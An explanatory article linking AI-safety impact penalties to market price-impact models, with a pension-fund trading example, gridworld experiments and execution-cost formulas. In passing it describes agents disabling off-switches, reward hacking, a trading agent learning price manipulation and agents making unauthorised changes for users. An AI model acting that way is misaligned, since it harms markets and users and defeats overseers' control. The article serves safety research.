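# Limiting an AI agent's influence on its environment: what price impact in markets shows

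## What does it mean to limit an agent's influence, and why study it in markets?

An impact penalty is a term a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its environment. The agent is a program that picks actions to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward is a number the designer has tied to some task. Researchers in AI safety have worked on such penalties since about 2015, in the hope that an agent penalized for changing its environment will do less damage while it pursues an ordinary goal. Since the 1980s, economists, and later physicists, have studied a closely related quantity called price impact, which is how much a trader's own orders move a market price.

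For example, a pension fund might instruct an agent to buy 400,000 shares of a company before the close of trading. The shares open at $50, and about ten million of them trade on a normal day, so the order is 4% of normal daily volume. As the agent buys, it uses up the cheapest offers, other traders notice the demand, and the price climbs. Suppose this effect grows steadily until, at the close, the price is 20 cents higher than it would have been without the agent. The agent then overpays by an average of 10 cents a share, or $40,000 in total. These figures are invented but plausible.

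### A penalty on change

Designers penalise change in general because nobody can list every change that would do harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and other rooms will contain other things. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest zero value, so the agent may wreck any of it for a tiny gain on the task.

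Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task, but nobody knows how to write the environment part, which has to cover everything that should stay as it is. Drawing on earlier work, they note that people have already arranged the places where agents operate to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. A penalty on change can therefore roughly stand in for the environment part. The agent maximises its reward minus the penalty, and the designer picks a weight that sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of change. Amodei and colleagues also mention capping the agent's impact with a limited "budget".

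Measuring change requires a reference point, which researchers call the baseline. The starting state of the world is a poor baseline, as Amodei and colleagues point out, because an agent that had to stay close to it would resist every other source of change, including the weather and other people. Most proposals therefore compare the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. For the fund's agent, the penalty would be proportional to those 20 cents.

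Armstrong and Levinstein had very powerful systems in mind, and they observe that an instruction to filter spam is compatible with shutting down the internet. Present-day agents show the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes computer-use agents that add items to a shopping cart or enrol the user in services without being asked. The people who write the scoring rules often cannot foresee such errors. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work, several language models completed most of their tasks but differed sharply in how often they made changes the user had not authorised. More recent work on penalties includes *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which replaces the penalty's fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs, giving formal guarantees on how often the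 agent breaks its limits.

### Side effects and manipulation

The 20-cent rise hurts anyone else who buys that afternoon, because they pay more. The agent would also do better if the price stayed the same. Like the broken vase, the rise is a side effect, a change that the agent causes without gaining from it.

Suppose instead that the fund already owns two million shares of the company and rewards the agent for the value of the whole portfolio at the closing price. The agent still overpays $40,000 for the new block, but a rise of 20 cents adds $400,000 to the recorded value of the old holding. The agent now has a manipulative incentive, meaning that it can gain by changing something it was not meant to use as a means, in this case the price. Amodei and colleagues treat cases like this separately, as reward hacking. In their example, a cleaning robot earns reward for an environment free of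 messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none.

Under the original instructions, the agent gains nothing from the price rise, so even a light impact penalty leads it to buy more gently. Under the altered instructions, the agent does gain from the price rise, and the penalty has to exceed that gain. At a rate of $1 million per dollar of price movement, the agent loses $200,000 for raising the price by 20 cents and still comes out ahead. The designer can raise the rate, but the same rate would then apply to an agent with the original, honest task. For that agent, the $200,000 penalty is already five times what the price rise costs the fund, and it may well leave much of the block unbought. The capability cost of a limit on an agent's impact is the task performance the agent gives up because of the limit.

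Another remedy is to remove the gain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen part of the environment. If that part is the share price, the agent's reward values the old holding at the price the shares would have had without the agent, and the $400,000 gain disappears. The agent may still move the price, however. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method removes a reason to influence something but does not prevent the influence, so it is safe only where unintended influence rarely does harm, a property they call stability. The agent might even buy less carefully than before, because the price increases its own orders cause no longer count against it. A remedy for manipulation can therefore leave side effects unchanged or make them worse,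 and a penalty that is more than enough for side effects can still leave manipulation profitable.

### The vocabulary of price impact

The unaffected price is the price that would have occurred without the agent's trades. Klöck, Schied and Sun (2012), in *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool*, write the price at which a trader deals as the unaffected price plus the trader's own impact. Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes*, define price impact as the difference between the price with the agent's trades and the unaffected price, and require that the comparison hold the market's other random shocks fixed. Nobody observes the unaffected price. Impact is temporary if it affects only the current trade, transient if it fades over time, and permanent if it stays in the price.

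Even very active markets offer only small volumes for immediate purchase (Bouchaud, 2009, *Price Impact*), so large investors usually split one decision into many small orders spread over hours, days or weeks. Together these orders form a metaorder, such as the fund's purchase of 400,000 shares. Each purchase tends to make the next one more expensive. The average impact of a metaorder grows with the square root of its size, a finding known as the square-root law. In the version Bouchaud quotes, impact is roughly the volatility of the price multiplied by the square root of the order's share of trading volume. If a stock typically moves 2% a day, the order is 4% of the day's volume and the law's constant is set to one, the impact is 0.4%, or the 20 cents assumed above. Doubling the order would raise the impact to about 28 cents.

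Execution cost is the money a trader loses because its own orders move the price against it, plus fees and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling quotes). *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) relates it to implementation shortfall, a common measure equal to what the trader paid minus what the shares would have cost at the initial price. Fast buying pushes the price up, while slow buying leaves the trader exposed to other price moves in the meantime. A single day's shortfall includes both effects. If good news lifts the stock by 50 cents just after the open and the agent's orders add 10 cents to what the fund pays per share, the shortfall is 60 cents a share.

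A round trip is a series of trades that begins and ends with no holding. Modellers call it price manipulation, or dynamic arbitrage, when a round trip has a positive expected profit that comes only from the trader's own price impact. This definition comes from the economists Huberman and Stanzl (2004). *Optimal Trade Execution with Uncertain Volume Target* (2018) states the same condition as a round trip whose expected cost is negative. The definition does not refer to intent, and it is narrower than the everyday meaning of "manipulation". For example, it excludes an agent that buys to inflate a year-end valuation and never sells, because that agent has not made a round trip.

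### Why a market is a good test

Outside markets, it is often hard even to say what an agent's impact was. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and expect to need millions of them, if not billions. The answer also depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues remark that a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on the description. A trader affects more than the price, including the orders that other people place in response, but that single number reflects most of what matters to those people.

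The baseline is also easier to choose in a market. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. If a trader does nothing, everyone else can still trade. The trader fails to buy the fund's shares, but causes no damage.

Trades also repeat thousands of times, so analysts can average their impact. The impact of a single execution is hard to measure, as *Non-average price impact in order-driven markets* (2021) explains, because an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it and separate the effect from noise. Averaging over many executions lets unrelated price movements cancel out. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assembles artificial metaorders from public trade records. On two years of trading in EuroStoxx futures, this method recovered a clean square-root law over sizes that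 differ by a factor of ten thousand. When the researchers flipped the buy and sell labels at random, the measured impact vanished, as it should. Estimates from other assets and datasets have a similar shape, with impact typically rising less than proportionally with volume, according to the summary in *Optimal Execution with Passive Market Impact* (2026). An average alone does not show that trades cause price changes, however. Bouchaud points out that purchases would also precede price rises if traders were merely good at forecasting them.

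Finally, gains and losses in a market are measured in money. An impact penalty normally weighs reward against change, which have no common unit, so the weight between them is a matter of judgement. A trader's execution cost, profit from manipulation and harm to other buyers are all in dollars and can be compared directly. These features make a market an unusually easy case. If a penalty fails where impact is one number with an obvious baseline, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a household or a hospital. Success in a market would be much weaker evidence about how it would perform in those settings.

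### Where the two literatures meet

Research on impact penalties developed separately from research on price impact, and the two are only loosely connected. In AI safety, Farquhar and colleagues use the term delicate state for a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. One of their examples is the market price of an asset. A designer might know which price would be best, but the law may forbid rewarding an agent for producing it, since deliberate influence on the price can count as market manipulation. They do not develop this example, and their experiments involve a blocked footpath and a content recommender.

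In finance, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent by trial and error in a simulated market where some round trips were profitable. When prices were not too volatile, it learned to make money by moving the price, without being given a model of how prices respond to trades. They call this closely related to reward misspecification, in which an objective fails to capture what the designer wants. Neither paper tests an impact penalty on a trading agent, so calculations like the ones about the pension fund apply ideas from both literatures but don't appear in either.

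Limiting an agent's influence in this way raises three questions. The first is whether a designer can estimate the agent's effect well enough to penalise it, when nobody ever sees the unaffected price. The second is when a limit makes manipulation unprofitable and when it only makes manipulation smaller. The third is how much the limit reduces what the agent can accomplish. Armstrong and Levinstein treat this as half of their problem, because an AI with too little impact does no useful work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports both effects for a simple safeguard in language models. On 115 tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but lowered their scores for completing the user's goal by 13–17 points. For the pension fund, the equivalent loss is the shares that its agent never buys.

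## How have safety researchers defined and penalised impact?

Nearly all the impact penalties that safety researchers have proposed fit one formula:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the environment, b is the baseline state, and d is a deviation measure, which gives the distance of s from b as a number. The weight λ converts deviation into lost reward. Lindner and colleagues use this form to compare proposals because a designer can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately. They take the idea from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, who traced several kinds of bad behaviour in penalised agents to one or other of these choices in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

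A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Breaking eggs is irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making omelettes. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for each irreversible change, gains 50 for an omelette, and gains 1 for the time saved by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. It then breaks the eggs and walks around the vase.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But eaten sushi is a deviation from the starting state, and with two of the three deviation measures tested, the agent took the dish off the belt.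 This is interference, in which an agent stops a change that it did not cause and that has nothing to do with its task.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a formal test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty remains. The penalty creates an incentive to interfere if any course of action then scores better than the default one, such as doing nothing.

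The inaction baseline passes this test in the sushi world. It is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But the baseline causes a different problem in a second gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase smashes in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step for the rest of the episode. With many of the deviation measures, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its 50 points and put the vase back on the belt. This is offsetting, in which the agent undoes the useful result of its own task.

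*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the result of each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing from that step on, given everything it has already done. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would add another penalty.

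The stepwise baseline fails to penalise delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the vase is falling in the baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty. Designers handle this with rollouts, which use a model of the environment to simulate what follows from the action and what follows from doing nothing. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables a switch within two steps. If the agent values staying on at one point per step and discounts the future by 0.4% per step, a one-step comparison gives it a penalty of 1 point for disabling the switch at the first step, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives it a penalty of 250.

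Even rollouts fail in an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent, already penalised, gains nothing by closing the door behind it. With the ordinary inaction baseline, it would close the door.

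Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either allow both kinds of offsetting or remove both. They argue that a good baseline would let an agent undo changes it made on the way to its goal, such as the open door, but would stop it from undoing the consequences of reaching the goal, such as the intact vase. Such a baseline requires a model of what causes what. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the ordinary inaction baseline for catching delayed effects. One proposal for avoiding the bad kind of offsetting is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a large enough reward could make the agent ignore other damage, that many tasks have no finishing point, and that the agent would acquire a reason to resist being switched off.

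These experiments did not involve markets, but the same failures could arise with the pension fund's agent from the previous section, which is penalised $1 million per dollar of price movement. If the baseline is the opening price of $50 and good news lifts the stock by 50 cents, the agent incurs a $500,000 penalty. It can reduce the penalty by selling shares to push the price back down, which is interference. If the baseline is the unaffected price and the fund pays the agent for each share as it buys it, the agent can buy the block, collect the reward and then sell to bring the price back towards the baseline, which is offsetting. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the agent is penalised only for the immediate effect of each order. If other traders notice the buying and push the price up ten minutes later, the baseline already includes their reaction, so the agent is not penalised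 for it.

### Four ways to measure deviation

Armstrong and Levinstein made one of the first formal attempts. They suppose that a signal must pass through a wire to switch the AI on, with a tiny chance that something blocks it, so that "the AI never ran" is a real possibility with its own probabilities. They then describe each possible world by its values on their long list of unrelated variables. The penalty is

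R = the largest value, over all possible lists w, of |P(w, if the AI is on) − P(w, if the AI is off)|

In words, R is the biggest change the AI makes to the probability of any one detailed outcome. The AI's total score is its task score minus μR, where μ has the same role as λ. The task score has an upper limit so that the AI cannot justify a huge impact with an even bigger gain.

Taken literally, this formula hardly distinguishes large impacts from enormous ones. Consider a single variable, the closing price of the pension fund's stock to the nearest cent. If the price varies by about $1 a day in a bell curve, no single closing price has a probability above 0.4%, so R cannot exceed 0.4 percentage points. An agent that shifts the whole curve by $3 already incurs almost the full penalty, and shifting it by $30 adds almost nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum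 could work, and they sketch alternatives. One measures how much of the data about the future an observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. Another takes many different utility functions (numerical scores for how good an outcome is) and checks whether switching the AI on changes the expected score on any of them. They ran no experiments with any of these measures.

The next group of measures were based on which states the agent could still reach, rather than on lists of variables. The reachability of a state y from a state x is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A nearby state has a reachability close to 1, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Earlier research on safe exploration had used the reachability of the starting state as a safety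 condition. When this measure is turned into a penalty, any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred without increasing its penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which covers all states instead of one:

d(s, b) = the average, over all states y, of max(reachability of y from b − reachability of y from s, 0)

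Relative reachability penalises the agent for every state that has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, and gives it no credit for states that have become easier to reach. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quick route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. Both moves are strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple unreachability penalty therefore failed with every baseline, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

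The penalty grows with the size of an effect, though perhaps less than a designer would expect. Suppose that the only things that can change in a room are its 100 vases, each either whole or broken, and that γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all possible states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, so the penalty is 0.75. The tenth vase adds less than 0.001, and an agent that has broken ten adds almost nothing to its penalty by smashing the other ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would bring human judgement back into the formula.

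Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, generalises this from reaching states to pursuing goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that the agent does not pursue but must stay able to pursue. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect in future if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

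penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

reward for the agent = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Dividing the penalty by the scale turns it into a proportion, so its size no longer depends on whether the auxiliary goals give rewards in ones or in thousands.

To illustrate with the box problem, suppose the task gives 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and the settings are the paper's defaults of λ = 0.67 and a 0.4% discount per step. Auxiliary goal A rewards keeping the box in the open part of the room, and goal B rewards being near the exit. The Q-values here are invented, and for simplicity the steps between the push and the goal carry no penalty. Once the episode ends, the agent can attain nothing further on any auxiliary goal, so reaching the task's goal incurs the full penalty of λ and is worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 points.

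| Action | Q for A | Q for B | Penalty ÷ scale | Cost at λ = 0.67 | Discounted goal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 120 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push box aside, reach goal 6 steps later | 118 | 82 | 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.322 | 0.309 |
| Push box into corner, reach goal 4 steps later | 48 | 88 | 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.325 | 0.057 |

Without a penalty, the agent would wedge the box into the corner, because that route is quicker and so earns a slightly larger discounted reward (0.984 against 0.976). With these numbers, the penalty makes the agent push the box aside instead if λ is between about 0.02 and 0.98. At lower values it still wedges the box into the corner, and at higher values it stands still.

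In the corner row, the penalty counts the 8 points the agent gains on goal B as well as the 72 it loses on goal A. Turner and colleagues include gains deliberately. An agent that expects people to switch it off can attain very little if it does nothing, so disabling the off-switch raises what it can attain on almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hold an agent back from desirable changes.

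Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each with a different trap: a crate and a corner, a person in the way, an off-switch, a vase on a belt, and a pallet moving towards a person. An agent that used stepwise baselines and rollouts, and penalised gains as well as losses, avoided all five. Removing any one of these features made it fail in at least one world. The versions that penalised only losses or lacked rollouts disabled the off-switch, and the version with the ordinary inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. The auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to states and contained no information about vases or people, yet as few as five goals were enough. This is surprising, though these worlds contain only a handful of objects, and almost any random goal there is likely to depend on the one object at risk.

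The fourth proposal comes from Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, and it adds a reward instead of subtracting a penalty. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent therefore earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

extra reward = β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and each task consists of reaching one particular state. Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need for the task from where it is now. Nᵢ′ is the number that an imaginary second agent would need if it had followed the baseline until now. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks, and D equals 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. (Where chance plays a part, the last term becomes an expected value.)

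The second agent is meant to prevent interference. An agent that rescues the sushi could later do tasks that involve sushi, but these add nothing to the formula. In the second agent's world the customer has eaten the dish, so Nᵢ′ is infinite and the term is zero. In tests, the agent took the sushi in every episode when there was no second agent, and left it alone when there was one. Where nothing happens by chance, the formula creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so its main contribution is to justify the penalty, which the earlier work did not do.

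The experiments also showed how fast the computation grows. The future-task reward eliminated side effects in three gridworlds when it was calculated exactly, but the exact calculation ran out of memory in a fourth, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the reward cut side effects in that puzzle from 3 per episode to about 1. Relative reachability has a similar problem, because its exact form needs the distance between every pair of states.

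### Setting the weight

Turner and colleagues describe λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. Lindner and colleagues offer a more practical reading, in which an agent with any fixed λ behaves as if it faced a hard limit on its impact, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. A designer who knows what limit to impose can in principle find the matching λ.

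Usually the designer doesn't know what λ to use, and the natural procedure is to start with one so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A designer could lower λ a million times while the AI still does nothing, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. They also suspect that a safe range may not exist, since the mere news that an AI had done something could change economic policy or the future of AI development. In the box example the safe range is wide, but only because wedging the box carries twenty times the penalty of moving it aside and saves the agent just two steps.

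The published experiments avoid this difficulty in a way that a real-world designer could not. In their 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had that measure would hardly need an impact penalty. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 rule is more realistic, since it chooses the heaviest weight that still lets the agent complete its task.

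*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* removes the fixed weight. Its penalty copies the attainable-utility formula but replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models that rate each action for honesty or harm. After every step, the program updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss measures the harm that just occurred on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore offset one violation, so the average settles at one violation in every ten steps.

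The guarantee is that the average loss over the first n steps is at most α + (K/η + 1)/n, where K is the distance between the initial λ and a value high enough to make the agent always choose the safe default. If K is 1 and η is 0.1, the second term is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 0.1 points after 10,000. Actual results were much closer to the target in a text adventure game where human annotators had labelled the unethical choices. An unrestrained language-model agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54 points. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, and the scores were 39.5, 49 and 55.5. The strictest target lowered the agent's score by about a quarter, and the loosest did not lower it.

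This method answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about tuning, but only where mistakes are tolerable, because λ rises after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati, who developed it, say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs a default action known to be harmless and a report of the loss after each step. The reports can be late or noisy, provided the errors average out to zero. A trading agent would need an estimate of its price impact after every order.

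### Penalties on harm

A different approach in recent work is to penalise harm to particular people instead of change in general. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the utility of an action as

utility = outcome − β · (harm rate)

The harm rate is the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action, such as a milder treatment. Li and colleagues present this as a contribution to research on fairness and risk, and their review of related work does not discuss impact penalties. But their formula has the same structure as an objective with an impact penalty. It takes a task score and subtracts a weighted departure from a baseline, which here is the reference action.

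Their opening example has four patients who each choose between surgery and medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but on each occasion it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives a total of 29 and halves the average harm rate to one in four. The two policies' total scores across the patients are 30 − 4β and 29 − 2β, so the safer policy scores higher when β exceeds 0.5.

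This approach counts a deviation as impact only if it leaves somebody worse off, so the agent is not penalised for harmless or beneficial changes. But the designer has to know whose outcomes matter and have data on them. The penalty therefore cannot serve the original purpose of impact penalties, which was to cover side effects that nobody thought to list, such as a broken vase.

The harm rate is also hard to measure, because it compares a patient's outcomes under surgery and medication, and no patient has both on the same occasion. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose that surgery is better by 1 point on average and that outcomes under each treatment have a standard deviation of 2. Their formula for normal distributions then gives a harm rate of 36% if the two outcomes are uncorrelated and 13% if their correlation is 0.9. The data cannot show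 which figure is right, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. The unaffected price is hard to measure for the same reason, since it too is the result of something that did not happen.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses a no-agent baseline to grade outcomes and doesn't propose a penalty. A robot that breaks a vase leaves people worse off than if nobody had deployed it, so its performance is detrimental but far from catastrophic. To measure how catastrophic an outcome is, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. An outcome is more catastrophic the closer its value is to that point, as if the agent were undoing the benefits of past human effort.

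### Can a definition of impact be neutral?

Both of these 2026 papers rely on some account of what people want. Impact penalties were meant to work without one, but a long-standing objection is that they can't. Everything an agent does changes the world, down to the positions of atoms, and Armstrong and Levinstein concede that they really want to rule out *important* impact. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel call a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

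Lindner and colleagues illustrate the objection with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system earns reward for output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The penalty is smaller for the toxic reaction, and no value of λ corrects this, because a λ high enough to prevent the toxic waste would also make the system shut the plant down.

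In the best-known reply, Turner and colleagues define impact as a change in what agents can attain. Spilled paint matters more than displaced air because it gets in the way of many goals, including keeping the floor clean. A designer doesn't need to know which goals are right, because an agent that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. In the chemical plant, poison in the river would hinder many goals and extra oxygen would hinder few, so a penalty on changes in attainable utility could distinguish between them, which a penalty on mass cannot do.

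This reply is an improvement, but it moves the value judgement into the choice of auxiliary goals. Poisoning the river raises the penalty only if some of those goals depend on the river. Random goals were enough in a gridworld with one crate. In a large environment, the designer would have to choose goals that cover what people care about, and Lindner and colleagues observe that this choice is open to the same mistakes as writing a reward. The agent's abilities are also an imperfect stand-in for people's, since an agent that has no use for clean water loses nothing when the river is poisoned.

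Even when everyone agrees on the goals and the units, measuring the impact of a price change requires a judgement. Suppose the pension fund's agent raises the price by 20 cents, and other investors trade a million shares among themselves at the higher price. Compared with the old price, the buyers lose $200,000 and the sellers gain $200,000. A measure that counts all changes, as attainable utility preservation does, puts the impact at $400,000. One that counts only losses, as relative reachability does, puts it at $200,000, and one that subtracts losses from gains puts it at zero. To choose between these figures, the designer has to decide whether the sellers' gain makes up for the buyers' loss.

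## How do execution-cost models describe the effect of a trade?

A trader counts only its own loss, so it doesn't have to weigh other buyers' losses against sellers' gains. Execution-cost models predict the trader's loss from the size and timing of its orders. They all add the trader's impact to the price that would have held without its trades, but they differ in how impact depends on order size and how long the impact lasts.

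### Why orders move prices

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, traced impact to the chance that a buyer knows something. The model has three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers, who take the other side of every trade, see only the total of all orders and cannot tell who sent them. They set the price equal to the value they expect, given that total. A large net purchase may come from an insider with good news, so they raise the price. If value and noise trading both follow bell curves, the rule is a straight line:

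p = p₀ + K(x + u)

Here p₀ is the expected value before trading, x is the insider's order, u is the noise traders' combined order, and K is a constant usually called Kyle's lambda. Sales count as negative orders.

The insider takes into account that buying raises the price. If the true value is v, the expected profit is (v − p₀ − Kx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/2K. In other words, the insider stops once their own buying has closed half of the gap between price and value. The market makers' best estimate, given an insider who behaves this way, leads to

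K = σᵥ / 2σᵤ

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's value, as the market makers see it, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' order. An order moves the price more when there is more private information to fear, and less when there is more random trading for an insider to hide in.

Suppose σᵥ is $1 and σᵤ is one million shares. K is then 50 cents per million shares, so the pension fund's order for 400,000 shares raises the price by 20 cents, because the market makers can't know that the fund has no private information. An insider who knows that the $50 share is worth $51 buys a million shares, pushes the price to $50.50 on average and expects to make $500,000. The noise traders lose this money, since the market makers break even on average. If noise trading doubled, the insider would trade and earn twice as much, but the price would be no more volatile.

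### Trading cost against risk

If impact were permanent and proportional to trade size, as in Kyle's model, the fund would gain nothing by buying slowly. However it timed its purchases, it would pay an average of half the final price rise in extra cost per share. Obizhaeva and Wang (2013) point out in *Optimal trading strategy and supply/demand dynamics* that, with this kind of impact, the cost of an order split into many small trades approaches ½KX², where X is the number of shares. For the fund, that is $40,000, whether it buys over a day or within minutes.

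Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, added a cost of haste. They divide the available time T into intervals of length τ. Their equations describe a seller, and for a buyer the signs reverse. Let nₖ be the number of shares the trader buys in interval k, and xₖ the number still to buy afterwards. Then

market price: Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + σ√τ · ξₖ + γnₖ

price paid: Sₖ₋₁ + c + (η/τ)nₖ

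In the first line, σ is the price's volatility, ξₖ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and γ is the permanent impact per share. Modellers usually keep permanent impact linear because, as Klöck and colleagues note, linearity rules out profitable round trips. In the second line, c is half the spread plus any fees, and η sets the strength of temporary impact. Temporary impact depends on the pace of buying, nₖ/τ, and disappears by the next interval.

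The trader's total cost is uncertain, with this mean and variance:

E = ½γX² + cX + (η′/τ) · Σ nₖ², where η′ = η − ½γτ

Var = σ²τ · Σ xₖ²

The first two terms of E are the same for every schedule. The third is smallest when the trader buys the same amount in each interval. The variance is smallest when the trader buys everything at once, because shares it has yet to buy expose it to price movements. Almgren and Chriss have the trader minimise E + a · Var, where a measures the trader's dislike of risk. They derive a as the Lagrange multiplier for a cap on variance, and Lindner and colleagues later interpreted the weight in an impact penalty similarly.

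To find the best schedule, they set the derivative of E + a · Var with respect to each xⱼ to zero. The result can be rearranged as

nⱼ − nⱼ₊₁ = κ²τ²xⱼ, where κ² = aσ²/η′

So the trader buys less in each interval than in the one before, and the drop is proportional to the amount it still has to buy. When the intervals are very short, η′ is practically equal to η and the schedule becomes

x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

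where sinh(z) is (e^z − e^−z)/2. If T is long, the remaining order shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each period of length 1/κ.

For the fund, T is one day, σ is $1 and γ is 50 cents per million shares, as in the Kyle example. We assume that buying evenly all day adds a temporary 5 cents to the price of each share, and we ignore the spread. A patient trader has a = 0, and an urgent one has a = 10⁻⁶ per dollar, as in Almgren and Chriss's example. The urgent trader's κ is then about 2.8 per day.

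| | Patient trader | Urgent trader |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in first quarter of day | 100,000 | 204,900 |
| Bought in second quarter | 100,000 | 103,300 |
| Bought in third quarter | 100,000 | 55,400 |
| Bought in last quarter | 100,000 | 36,400 |
| Expected cost of permanent impact | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected cost of temporary impact | $20,000 | $29,600 |
| Standard deviation of total cost | $231,000 | $165,000 |

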